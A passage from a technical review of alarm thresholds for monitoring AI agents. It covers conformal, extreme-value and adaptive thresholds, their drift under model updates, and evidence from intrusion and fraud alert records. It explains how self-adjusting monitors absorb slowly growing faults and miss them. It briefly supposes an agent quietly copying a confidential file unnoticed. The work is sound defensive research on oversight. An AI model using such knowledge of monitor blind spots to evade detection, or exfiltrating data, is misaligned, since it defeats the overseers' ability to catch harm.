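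*FourStat* (November 2026) has the same limitation. It compared several threshold rules on series in which its detector had already found the anomaly. Across nine kinds of anomaly, F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.62 for three standard deviations and from 0.29 to 0.68 for POT. But raising the multiplier from two to five standard deviations also improved F1 for all nine. Each series contained a single anomaly, which favours high thresholds, so POT may have scored higher only because it set a higher threshold.

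Comparisons that do measure the rate are often too small to tell the methods apart. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) tested five models of financial losses over 500 days. At a 1% target, five exceedances were expected, and every model had between three and five, including one based on a bell curve. The models differed more at a 5% target, with 12 to 25 exceedances against an expected 25. Even over Schmitt's 1,751 days, a standard test could not distinguish actual rates as low as 0.63% or as high as 1.48% from the 1% target.

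*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), a study of how to find faulty stretches of data from a particle detector, has a better design. It tests the thresholds by giving each method a conformal threshold at 1% and measuring the false-alarm rate on clean test data. It tests the scores separately, by comparing how much each method detects when its threshold allows exactly 1% false alarms on those data.

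Studies that report F1 can add similar checks. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) uses labels to pick the best-performing threshold, but also reports the gap between its nominal and actual false-alarm rates. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) compares the F1 it achieved with the highest F1 any threshold could have reached. A large difference between the two suggests a badly placed threshold, while a low maximum suggests that the score can't separate the anomalies. This comparison doesn't show whether a promised false-alarm rate held.

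### The tested range of each method

| Method | Target α | Calibration units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, on email | 1% | 2,000 | 0.1% to 0.8% |
| POT, up to 16 features | 1% | 5,900 to 57,100 | 0.96% to 1.14% |
| POT, up to 16 features | 0.1% | 5,900 to 57,100 | 0.01% to 0.16% |
| GPD with profile-likelihood interval, simulated | 0.1% to 0.001% | 3,163 to 10,000 | within target in all but one case |
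| Same, river flow | 0.1% | about 3,650 days | within target |

The three-standard-deviation rule has no row because none of these experiments tested whether it keeps its nominal 0.135%.

The company's target of 1 in 10,000 with 10,000 sessions falls within the range of the simulations, but none of the tests on real data here had enough harmless units to check a rate that low. The lack of such a test matters much more for the GPD than for the conformal threshold, whose average false-alarm rate follows from exchangeability alone. This is because ξ never exceeded 1/3 in the simulations, while the power law drawn through the tool calls in *TraceLab* has a ξ of about 0.9.

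## How long does a threshold stay valid when agents and tasks change?

Every threshold described so far relies on new harmless sessions resembling the recorded ones. Companies often break this assumption by updating models, adding tools, admitting new users and assigning new tasks. If a company switches to a new model, its whole calibration set may go out of date at once. Other changes are slow, as when developers gradually trust their agents with larger jobs.

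### What a change does to the alarm rate

In the worked example, a threshold of 21.5 gives one false alarm a day. How much a change in agents or tasks affects that rate depends on which part of the distribution it alters.

| Change in harmless sessions | False alarms a day |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 1.2 |
| The tail exponent falls from 3 to 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Every score doubles | 8 |
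| 1% of sessions are a new task, and a tenth of those exceed τ | 11 |

When the tail is heavy, a small shift in the average barely affects the threshold's validity. The new task in the last row reduces it most, even though 99% of sessions are unchanged.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how updating a language model changes a monitor's false-alarm rate. Their monitor was a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and flags harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later public version without changing the monitor. In 18 such comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The usual accuracy check, which measures the chance that a harmful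 prompt scores higher than a harmless one, would not have revealed these changes because its result never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

New tasks can make a threshold just as unreliable. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) calibrated a text-similarity monitor on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, and the monitor flagged none of them. When the requests and the format of the source material changed, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from the first model and 69 of 192 from the second. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

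A new group of users can make the score itself unreliable, and changing the threshold can't fix that. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested monitors on customer-service agents, with a language model playing the customer. When a different model played the customer, the chance that a text-based score ranked a failed run above a successful one fell from 81% to 55%, where 50% is chance level. The same measure hardly changed for a score built from the agent's activations. These figures are rough, since the two datasets had only 21 and 13 successful runs.

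Some changes have less effect. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated their engine monitor on a smooth operating pattern, then ran it on engines that switched between regimes. On average it flagged 4.0% of clean windows, within the 5% target, though one repetition reached 6.1%.

### Forgetting or discounting old scores

The simplest response is to calibrate the threshold on a sliding window of the most recent sessions. Suppose the company uses the highest of the last 10,000 scores as its threshold, and every harmless score suddenly doubles. The threshold soon rises as new sessions enter the window, so the company gets about 2.4 false alarms on the first day instead of eight, and one a day after that. But 10,000 sessions is only one day's traffic, and Copilot's weekend sessions were fewer and longer than its weekday ones, so a threshold calibrated only on Sunday's sessions could be wrong for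 Monday.

Weighted conformal methods discount old scores gradually. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, set the threshold like this:

1. Give each past session a weight between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. A common choice is ρ^k for the session k places back, with ρ slightly below 1.
2. Add an imaginary session with weight 1 and an infinite score.
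3. Set τ to the lowest score for which the sessions above it hold at most a share α of the total weight.

For independent sessions, the chance of a false alarm is then at most

α + 2 × Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

where w_i is the weight of past session i and d_i is the total variation distance between its distribution and the new session's. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If nothing has changed, every d_i is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. If old sessions differ a lot, they do little harm as long as their weights are small.

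If the distribution moves by at most ε per session, the extra term in the bound is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If the distribution changed completely k sessions ago and has been stable since, the extra term is at most ρ^k.

Barber and colleagues tested weighting with ρ = 0.99 on forecasts designed to miss 10% of outcomes. When the data changed abruptly twice, ordinary conformal forecasts missed 16.5% of outcomes and weighted ones missed 11.6%. The miss rates were 16.2% and 11.2% under steady drift, and 14.8% and 11.0% on Australian electricity data.

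They also warn that the extra term, which is added to α, can be much larger than a very small target. At ρ = 0.99, the weights add up to about 99, which is too small a total for any target below 1%. A target of 1 in 10,000 needs ρ of at least 0.9999. At that value, the extra term stays above 1 in 10,000 for about 92,000 sessions, or nine days, after an abrupt change. The bound describes the worst case, and the real rate may recover much sooner, but the company has no useful guarantee during those nine days.

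*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, from IBM Research, learns the weights instead. Its scores are the errors of forecasting models already trained on large collections of time series. After every ten observations, the method adjusts the weights so that recent p-values spread more evenly between 0 and 1, as they should when nothing is wrong. On seven public datasets, using the forecasting model Chronos, the average gap between target and actual false-alarm rates was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for a fixed calibration set and 7.5 for a fitted bell curve. The three methods' actual rates at their best-scoring thresholds were 7.7%, 11.1% and 12.3%, so the test supports learned weights only at targets far looser than the company's. Barber and colleagues' bound also assumes weights fixed in advance, so it does not apply here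 unchanged.

### Moving the threshold after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method keeps a working level α_t and sets τ at the score that a share α_t of the calibration scores exceed. Applied to alarms, it updates that level after each session:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A false alarm lowers α_t, which raises the threshold. Every quiet session lowers the threshold slightly.

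Over T sessions, the actual false-alarm rate differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), for any data. Once α_t falls below 0 the monitor can't raise an alarm, and once it passes 1 every session triggers one, so α_t never moves far outside the range 0 to 1. The bound follows because too many or too few alarms over a long period would push α_t far outside that range.

Gibbs and Candès tested this on stock-market volatility with a 10% target error rate and γ = 0.005. They examined 12 stocks and plotted four for which a fixed level clearly failed. For those four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive method's error rate stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

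The same step size works badly for a target of 1 in 10,000. A single false alarm would take α_t from 0.0001 to about −0.0049, and each quiet session adds back only 0.0000005, so the monitor couldn't raise another alarm for about 9,800 sessions, or nearly a whole day. The long-run false-alarm rate would stay on target partly because of these periods without alarms. A step size of 0.0001 avoids them, but the rate is then guaranteed to be within 1 in 10,000 of the target only after 100 million sessions, or 27 years.

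Part of this problem is unavoidable. A perfect threshold gives 100 false alarms per million sessions on average, but chance moves the count by about ten either way. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved that any method that keeps the long-run count closer to its target than chance would must keep moving away from the correct threshold, even when nothing has changed. Looser control does not require this. They achieve it by using the ordinary conformal threshold and overriding it only when the running count is about to leave the permitted range.

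Later versions adapt faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adjusts as the size of the shift changes and bounds the error over short periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how it calculates past errors and keeps the same long-run guarantee.

All of these methods need feedback on their errors. A forecaster gets it when the outcome arrives, but a monitor's operator has to review each alarm. If the operator skips the review and counts every alarm as an error, correct alarms raise the threshold too.

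### Slow faults disappear into the baseline

A monitor that adjusts itself to keep its alarm rate constant will also adjust to a fault. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates how much warning such a monitor gives. He uses a simpler rule that moves the threshold directly:

τ_(t+1) = τ_t + η(e_t − α),

where e_t is 1 after any alarm and η sets how fast the threshold adapts.

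Suppose a software fault makes every agent send out too much data, which raises every score by δ. The monitor produces δ/η extra alarms in total, give or take one, and returns to its usual rate once the threshold has also risen by δ. This total doesn't depend on how long the fault lasts or how heavy the tail is.

If the fault instead grows by c per session, where c is less than η(1 − α), the alarm rate rises by c/η and stays there, no matter how large the fault becomes. In Atarmla's simulations with a 10% target, a fault that grew slowly to eight standard deviations never raised the measured alarm rate above 14%, while a sudden fault half that size raised it to 26%.

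If the company used η = 1 and a fault added one unit to every score each day, the monitor would raise two alarms a day instead of one. After 100 days, every session would score above 100, nearly five times the original threshold, but the monitor would still raise two alarms a day. DSPOT, which subtracts a moving average, has a similar weakness. The IBM paper even describes its method's quick adaptation to an anomalous stretch as a benefit, because it keeps the number of alarms down.

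Even a better algorithm can't always distinguish a fault from legitimate drift using scores alone. Suppose a monitor must tolerate legitimate drift of up to v per session in either direction. If a fault grows at 2v per session while legitimate activity falls at v, the scores are exactly the same as when legitimate activity grows at v and there is no fault. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check information other than the scores.

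### Keeping a fixed point of comparison

One safeguard is to run a frozen threshold beside the adaptive one. With the same growing fault, a threshold fixed at 21.5 would give about 7 alarms a day after ten days and 36 a day after fifteen. However, legitimate growth would also increase the number of alarms. Atarmla notes that testing against a fixed reference is enough only where every shift counts as a problem. A rise in frozen-threshold alarms should therefore lead to one investigation of the trend rather than 36 separate reviews.

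The company can also test for change without waiting for alarms, by counting the sessions that score above a level lower than the alarm threshold. In the worked example, about 200 sessions a day score above 3.68, with a standard deviation of 14 if sessions are independent. If every score rises by 10%, the count rises to about 266 on the first day. False alarms rise only from 1 to 1.3 a day, which would take months to notice.

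A change test should focus on changes that affect the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim compared three checks that need no new labels. The first estimated the false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of scores on stored harmless prompts. It flagged 92% of damaging updates and cleared 90% of harmless ones. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any difference in the scores, flagged more of the damaging updates but cleared only 54% of the harmless ones. The third checked how well the score ranked prompts and flagged 2% of the damaging updates. For heavy-tailed scores, counting how many exceed a fixed level is safer than using an estimate that depends on the standard deviation.

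The drift test also needs calibration. *Recursive Governance* (2026) compared 100 recent runs of each of 17 simulated agents with that agent's normal behaviour. Its test flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the other ten. An earlier, badly calibrated version of the test used a drift threshold more than twice as high and gave one of the seven only a mild warning.

An adaptive monitor's alarm rate can also reveal slow faults, because it varies much less than ordinary chance would suggest, so small changes stand out. In one of Atarmla's tests, a slow drift raised the alarm rate by 1.6 percentage points. A second detector that allowed for the alarm rate's smaller variation caught the drift in all 40 runs, while one that assumed ordinary chance variation caught it in 12%.

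The last safeguard is to recalibrate only on reviewed data, because a single harmful session in a one-day window can set τ for the whole day. As with the first calibration, reviewers need to check only the highest scores. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, though this depends on the stored prompts actually being harmless. Their monitor scores prompts, so they could rescore the stored ones. If the score depends on the agent's actions, the company has to run the new version of the agent on stored tasks, because old logs record only the old version's behaviour.

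### Exceptions that nobody removes

Security teams often do by hand what an adaptive monitor does automatically. When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, they add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer applies. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced these exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Most removals came within the first year after an exclusion was added, and almost none came after two years.

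Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack, although only 71 exclusions applied to such rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, but didn't test, that this is because analysts usually reconsider a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion stops the alarms that would prompt them to do so.

One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used for backup copies, which ransomware also uses before encrypting files. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the Program Files folders and left a comment asking users to replace that exclusion with the names of their own backup programs. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

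These figures describe a shared public collection, and a company's own rules may differ. The counts are approximate because they come from an automatic classifier. In a hand-checked sample, 83% of the additions it detected were genuine, excluding unclear cases.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving each exclusion an expiry or review date and showing maintainers at the time whether any other rule covers the gap. An agent monitor can do the same. If a yearly archive job keeps triggering alarms, the exclusion should name that job and its usual destination, and lapse before the next year's run unless someone renews it.

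### When to recalibrate

A planned change, such as a new model or tool, calls for recalibrating the threshold before release. With 1,000 trial sessions, the company can support a false-alarm target no stricter than 1 in 1,000 sessions, or up to ten false alarms a day on average. It can release the new version to everyone and accept the extra reviews for a day, until it has the 10,000 sessions needed to support a target of 1 in 10,000, or it can release to a few users first. Being 95% sure of meeting the stricter target takes about three days of full traffic.

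The company can watch for unannounced changes by looking for results that would be rare if nothing had changed. These figures assume one false alarm a day and independent sessions. If alarms cluster, the company should count clusters rather than individual alarms.

| Evidence | How often chance alone produces it |
|---|---|
| 5 or more false alarms in a day | about once in nine months |
| 15 or more false alarms in a week | about once in three years |
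| More than 250 sessions above 3.68 in a day | less than once in five years |

The last check reacts fastest when all scores rise together. The first check is better at catching a rare new task with very high scores. Such a task might add only ten sessions a day to the 200 that already score above 3.68.

Slow drift also requires scheduled recalibration, at an interval that depends on how fast harmless scores grow. If they grow by 5% a month, false alarms on the example's tail rise by about 16% a month. A company willing to accept 1.5 false alarms a day would then need to recalibrate a little more often than every three months. Each time, it should compare the new threshold with both the previous one and the original, because a slow fault can raise the threshold by a small and plausible amount at every recalibration. If the total rise is large and nobody can explain it, the old threshold should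 stay in force until someone has looked at the sessions that caused the increase.

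## How often do deployed intrusion and fraud systems raise false alarms?

Security teams and banks have run alarm systems for decades, and some have published the outcomes of their alarms. Their records cover far more traffic than the experiments in the previous sections, but they almost never include a false-alarm rate. Calculating that rate requires a count of the harmless events that raised no alarm, and most organisations study only the alarms. They can usually report the number of alarms and the precision, which is the share of alarms that were real.

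### 115 million alerts at a supercomputing centre

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. Its network monitor raises an alert when traffic triggers a rule, such as when a machine contacts 250 others within five seconds. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed the 115.6 million alerts that this monitor raised on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022.

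The monitor averaged about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,000 a day from December 2020. By then the team had improved its rules and begun blocking some attackers automatically. A botnet that scanned the network heavily in early 2018 had also raised the earlier average.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
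| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A harmless trigger is an alert from a rule that worked as intended on legitimate activity. About 2.7 million of these alerts came from outside firms testing the centre's defences with its agreement. Another 1.4 million came mostly from partner organisations' websites hosted on the centre's own machines. A further 2.6 million only reported logging problems.

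The precision of this system is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true positives, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The unknown alerts could include attacks that the team missed.

The 0.01% figure is also less reliable than it looks because it comes from only three attacks. One attack produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts linked to successful attacks, and the other two produced 12 and 1. Without the first attack, the share would have been about one alert in a million.

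Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day. If all nine team members worked eight hours every day and spent one minute on each alert, they could read fewer than a third of those left.

Even so, the false-alarm rate may have been low. Yang and colleagues mention that the log of network connections is several orders of magnitude larger than the alert log. If the connection log is at least a thousand times larger, the monitor raised no more than one alert per thousand connections. One alert can summarise a scan of hundreds of machines, so the share of connections covered by alerts would be somewhat higher than the number of alerts per connection.

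### Attacks that raised no useful alert

The centre suffered 11 successful attacks during the period, and network alerts could not detect four of them. In those four, attackers used stolen accounts to take credentials, leak data, send phishing emails or mine cryptocurrency. Account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the rest. The network monitor was weakest when an attacker took only a few small items, such as passwords or meeting notes. Lowering the threshold on the amount of data sent would hardly help, because ordinary users regularly send far more than that.

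A rule written for one specific behaviour can help. After the cryptocurrency case, the team wrote a rule for that behaviour, and it later caught another case with a single alert.

The attack with 1,101 alerts began in November 2021, when someone entered a server through a database account that had no password. The break-in itself triggered no alerts. Two minutes later, the server began scanning other machines and the alerts started. An analyst recognised the attack only after three and a half hours. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who had stayed quiet could have been hard to detect.

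They also checked whether the number of alerts was unusual. Machines averaged 0.14 alerts per four-hour window, with a standard deviation of 12.65, so the server's 1,100 alerts were about 87 standard deviations above the mean. A Poisson count with the same mean would have a standard deviation of only 0.37. The actual standard deviation is 34 times as large because a few machines raise very large numbers of alerts.

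A three-standard-deviation rule on these counts would set the threshold at about 38 alerts per window. It would catch the compromised server but miss the attacks that produced 12 alerts and 1 alert. Yang and colleagues don't report how many uncompromised machines exceeded 38, so this check doesn't give the rule's false-alarm rate.

A score based on rarity was more promising. It ranks each type of alert by how rarely it occurs and sums the ranks of all the types seen on one machine in a day. All three attacks from the later period were outliers on this score, but three cases are far too few for choosing a threshold.

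### A few rules cause most of the noise

In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) studied a commercial security centre that monitors other organisations' networks. Over 390 days, its rules raised about 30 million alerts, or about 77,000 a day, at two customers, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. In the same period, the centre reported 42 incidents in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded, or about one every nine days. The analysts did not have to read all of the alerts, because the total includes those from rules that the centre had switched off for being too noisy.

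The centre had about 290,000 rules, but just 791 fired during the study, excluding those that only provide background information. About 80% of those 791 raised less than one alert a day, while a small minority caused most of the work. An operator can therefore gain more by finding the few noisy rules than by making every rule stricter.

Rules that rarely raise alarms are worth keeping even when they are old. Ten of the 42 incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. New rules mattered too, since four other incidents triggered only a rule that was at most a week old.

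Many of the noisy rules fired on attempted attacks without checking whether they had succeeded. One looked for requests to the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites, and most of its false alarms involved servers that didn't run ColdFusion. Teuwen and Zambon suggested a version that fires only when the server answers such a request successfully. Repeated alerts were another common problem, which they addressed by limiting how often a rule could fire, for example to once per source address per minute.

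Throttling would cut the number of alerts by an estimated 99% for nine rules about Log4j, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. Nine rules is a small sample, but a live trial had a similar result. An analyst rewrote some of the centre's noisiest rules, and over 27 days the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts than the originals, a reduction of 167,245. On a public benchmark, the new rules also detected all the successful attacks that the old ones had. The live trial measured only the volume of alerts, so it can't show whether the rewritten rules would miss real attacks.

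Throttling merges repeated alerts, as do the declustering methods described earlier. This reduces reviewers' workload but doesn't make any decision more accurate. It also changes what counts as one alarm, so a reported 98% drop in alerts could come from better detection, more merging or both.

### Where "99% false positives" comes from

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security centres. The 99% figure comes from one lead analyst, who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". He was describing his experience of the work, and the interviewers did not check the figure against an alert log.

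They concluded that most of the alarms in that 99% had harmless triggers. Another interviewee described rules that flag outdated versions of Java. These rules correctly identify vulnerable software, but many companies know they have it and keep it for business reasons. A different rule looked for the database command "drop table" and fired whenever one customer sold a folding table of that name.

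Estimates also differ between workplaces. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, which matches the 99%, and another said 50 in 200, a precision of 25%.

All of these estimates concern precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Calling the figure a "99% false-positive rate" implies that the system flags nearly all harmless events, when it could flag 1 in 10,000 or fewer.

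### Money laundering and payment fraud

Banks in the United States must monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. Software or staff flag unusual activity, an investigator reviews it, and the bank files a suspicious activity report if the review supports the suspicion. People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of these alerts are false. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) gives the same range, but only as a frequently reported figure. Better figures come from a bank association and a government auditor.

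The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large US banks. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 reports for every 100 alerts. The ratio is approximate because one report can cover several alerts, and some reports begin with an employee's observation. The institute represents banks and ran the survey to support changes to the rules, so it had a reason to show the system was inefficient.

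A smaller bank reported a much lower share of its alerts. GAO, the US government's audit office, examined 11 banks, including a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty alerts led to an investigation, and nine, or about 0.1% of the total, led to a suspicious activity report. Each report cost the bank about $4,100, which is roughly $5 for each alert reviewed. Across the 11 banks, monitoring and investigating alerts made up about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, and completing and filing the reports made up 7%.

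Financial institutions filed 4.7 million reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

Payment fraud has a clearer outcome because victims complain. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Brazil's central bank on Pix, an instant payment system that handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. Customers contested 0.030% of transfers as fraudulent. Banks accepted fewer than one in five of these complaints, which amounted to 0.0056% of all transfers, or about one in 18,000. With fraud this rare, a monitor that caught 80% of it could raise false alarms on only about one in 22,000 legitimate transfers if half of its alarms were to be real. Some victims never complain, so the true rate of fraud is probably higher.

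### An unreported alert can still be real

In the Bank Policy Institute's figures, 96% of alerts did not lead to a separate report. This can happen for several reasons, so 96% is not necessarily the share of alerts that were false.

Banks generally have to report suspicious transactions only from $5,000 upwards, so an alert about a smaller crime can be correct without leading to a report. If one customer triggers 20 alerts and the bank files one report, the other 19 look false although all 20 concerned the same activity. The investigator may also see too little of the scheme to recognise it. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case in which criminals moved 863,000 reais from five victims through more than 20 accounts, in four rounds of transfers that took under five hours. A bank that held just one of those accounts might see only money arriving and leaving.

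A suspicious activity report records only a suspicion. In the 2017 survey, the median share of reports that led to follow-up enquiries from law enforcement was 4%. This is separate from the ratio of reports to alerts, which was also 4%. Follow-up enquiries probably understate how useful the reports are. GAO found that law-enforcement agencies had viewed at least 60% of all reports by the end of 2019, and the FBI searches every report electronically.

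If 1% of the 15.4 million alerts that the 19 banks closed without a report had been real, the banks would have missed about 154,000 cases, nearly a quarter as many as they reported. An operator can estimate how often reviewers wrongly close alerts by giving a random sample of closed alerts to a second reviewer with more time and information. A random sample of events that never raised an alert would help to measure the cases the system missed, but it would have to be very large if those cases are rare.

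### Setting thresholds from review capacity

Many teams start from the number of alerts they can review. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 people who write or manage detection rules. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised and 16 by its false positives, but only three mentioned the attacks it missed. Missed attacks are harder to count than alerts because a team may never learn about them.

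Fraud researchers build the same limit into their tests by flagging a fixed share of transactions with the highest scores. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, did this with 555,719 artificial card transactions, of which 2,145 were fraudulent. Flagging 1% of them produced 5,557 alerts, of which about 3,500 were false. The model caught 96% of the frauds, with a precision of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 0.63%. No model could have exceeded 39% precision, because there were far more alerts than frauds. When only 0.1% were flagged, all 556 alerts were correct, but they could cover only about a quarter of the frauds.

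A team with a fixed review budget also has to decide how to rank its alerts. On real online purchases, Wu's model caught 19% of the stolen money with a 1% budget, and 89% of the money it flagged was fraudulent. Multiplying each score by the size of the payment doubled the share of stolen money caught to 38% with the same reviewer workload, but only 33% of the flagged money was fraudulent. A company whose agents can do very different amounts of damage faces a similar choice.

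In Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, the timing of alerts matters as much as their number, because a bank can hold a suspicious payment for only 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody has reviewed it by then, the payment goes through and can't be reversed. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated this with about 1.1 million accounts and a limited team of analysts, using the central bank's data to make the traffic realistic.

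With a fixed threshold and analysts' hours spread without regard to when alerts arrived, 52% of alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. When the same number of hours was moved to the times when most alerts arrived, 2% expired.

A threshold set by dividing daily review capacity by daily volume can still produce more alerts than reviewers can handle at busy times of day. Suppose a team can review ten alerts an hour, day and night, and the threshold produces 240 alerts a day. If 120 of them arrive within four hours, the team can review about 40 in that time, and most of the others expire. The operator can schedule more reviewers for the busy hours, raise the threshold during them, or give reviewers longer to respond before an alert expires.

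The best rule also depended on the size of the review team. With full staffing, a fixed rule for alerting and blocking lost less money than one that accounted for the reviewers' queue. When Zeimarani and colleagues halved the team, the fixed rule lost its advantage in all 20 pairs of simulations. The simulator used several assumed values, including the cost of blocking an honest payment, so these results are better evidence that review capacity matters than of how much money a bank would save.

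Some security teams rank alerts instead of using a fixed threshold, and reviewers start with the most suspicious and continue until they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested rankings based on features such as how rare an alert was and how many kinds of alert had occurred nearby. On average over eight datasets, their best combination ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by the severity level the rule's author assigned.

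If reviewers read alerts in ranked order until their time runs out, they never exceed their budget, but they can still miss a real alert. One company in the study had 15,060 alerts in a week from six rules. In that queue, a ranking that places a real alert above a false one 92% of the time would put about 1,200 false alerts ahead of the average real one. Ranking also uses up the reviewers' time on quiet days, when a fixed threshold might raise no alarms.

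Uetz and colleagues mention security centres that reported large improvements after adopting such methods. One said its share of true alerts had risen from 7% to 33%. They describe these reports as anecdotal, so they ran their own tests.

### What the records say about threshold methods

The figures for the deployed systems do not include the false-alarm rate, which threshold methods are designed to control. The table compares these systems with two tests on artificial data, where researchers knew whether each transaction was fraudulent.

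| Source | Alerts | Share of alerts counted as real | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2020–2022 | 24,965 a day | 0.01% (successful attacks) | not published |
| Bank Policy Institute, 19 banks | about 44,000 a day | about 4% (reports filed) | not published |
| GAO, one community bank | about 19 a day | 0.1% (reports filed) | not published |
| Wu, artificial card data | 1% of transactions | 37% | 0.63% |
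| Nahimana and Gaba, artificial transfers | 0.005% of transactions | 89% | 0.0006% |

The last row also shows that precision can be misleading when it is reported without the share of cases caught. Nahimana and Gaba chose a threshold aimed at about 90% precision, and their model raised only 72 alerts in 1.43 million transactions. Of those alerts, 64 were correct, but about one transaction in a thousand involved laundering, so the model missed more than 95% of the laundering transactions.

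No published study appears to compare z-score, GPD and conformal thresholds on the same traffic in a deployed intrusion or fraud system. The closest tests used recorded or sampled data, and each covered only part of the comparison. Siffer and colleagues ran SPOT, their peaks-over-threshold method, on archived network traffic, and Bates and colleagues tried conformal p-values on card transactions with a far higher rate of fraud than usual. An organisation can't easily run the full comparison on its old alerts, because it would also need scores for the events that raised no alert, and an alert log leaves those out.

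The security records offer little evidence about which threshold formula is best, since most of the alerts came from rules that look for particular patterns. The supercomputing centre's monitor needed information about who was scanning and why, because a better estimate of the tail would not have shown that a scan came from a firm the centre had hired. Calibrating a threshold on traffic that included those scans could have raised it enough to hide hostile scans of the same size.

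The records show why statistical thresholds would work poorly at such sites. The median machine under attack at the supercomputing centre had 203 alerts over about two years, while one had 388,502. A single threshold for all machines would either flag the busiest ones constantly or miss large changes on the quiet ones. Harmless activity also changed abruptly. In early 2022, the outside testers began scanning for the Log4j flaw, and these scans caused 92% of the testers' 2.7 million alerts. Neither a GPD fit nor a conformal threshold based on the previous year's traffic would have kept its false-alarm rate through that change.

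### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lessons for agent monitoring concern context and record-keeping:

- **Permission.** An agent that deletes 500 files may be following instructions. The monitor should have access to the request and the user's permissions, or its reviewers will spend their time on harmless triggers.
- **The operator's own tests.** The most persistent "attacker" at the supercomputing centre, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented. A company that tests its agents with staged attacks should label those sessions before it calibrates anything.
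- **Noisy sources.** Alarms per rule and per agent can reveal one bad rule or one unusual workload that an overall average would hide.
- **Full records.** The supercomputing centre merged its scanning alerts and lost the addresses of the targets. Yang and colleagues had to recover them from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years. An agent monitor can merge alarms for its reviewers and still store every action behind them.
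- **Time limits.** If an agent's action waits for approval, the company has to plan for busy hours and decide what happens when nobody answers. Pix payments go through by default, which would be a poor choice for an action that can't be undone.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI agents. Strangers constantly scan any network open to the internet, which explains many of the supercomputing centre's failed attempts. A company's internal coding agents may face much less scanning, though an agent that reads web pages or emails can still encounter hostile instructions. Rates of money laundering or card fraud also can't be used to estimate how often agents do harm.

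Agent alerts may be easier to review than network alerts. A network alert often contains little more than addresses, a time and a rule name, while an agent's log can include the user's request and every step that followed. Mistakenly blocking a coding agent may also do less harm than mistakenly declining a customer's payment. But fraud victims eventually notice missing money and complain. If an agent quietly copies a confidential file, there may be no complaint to show that the monitor missed it.

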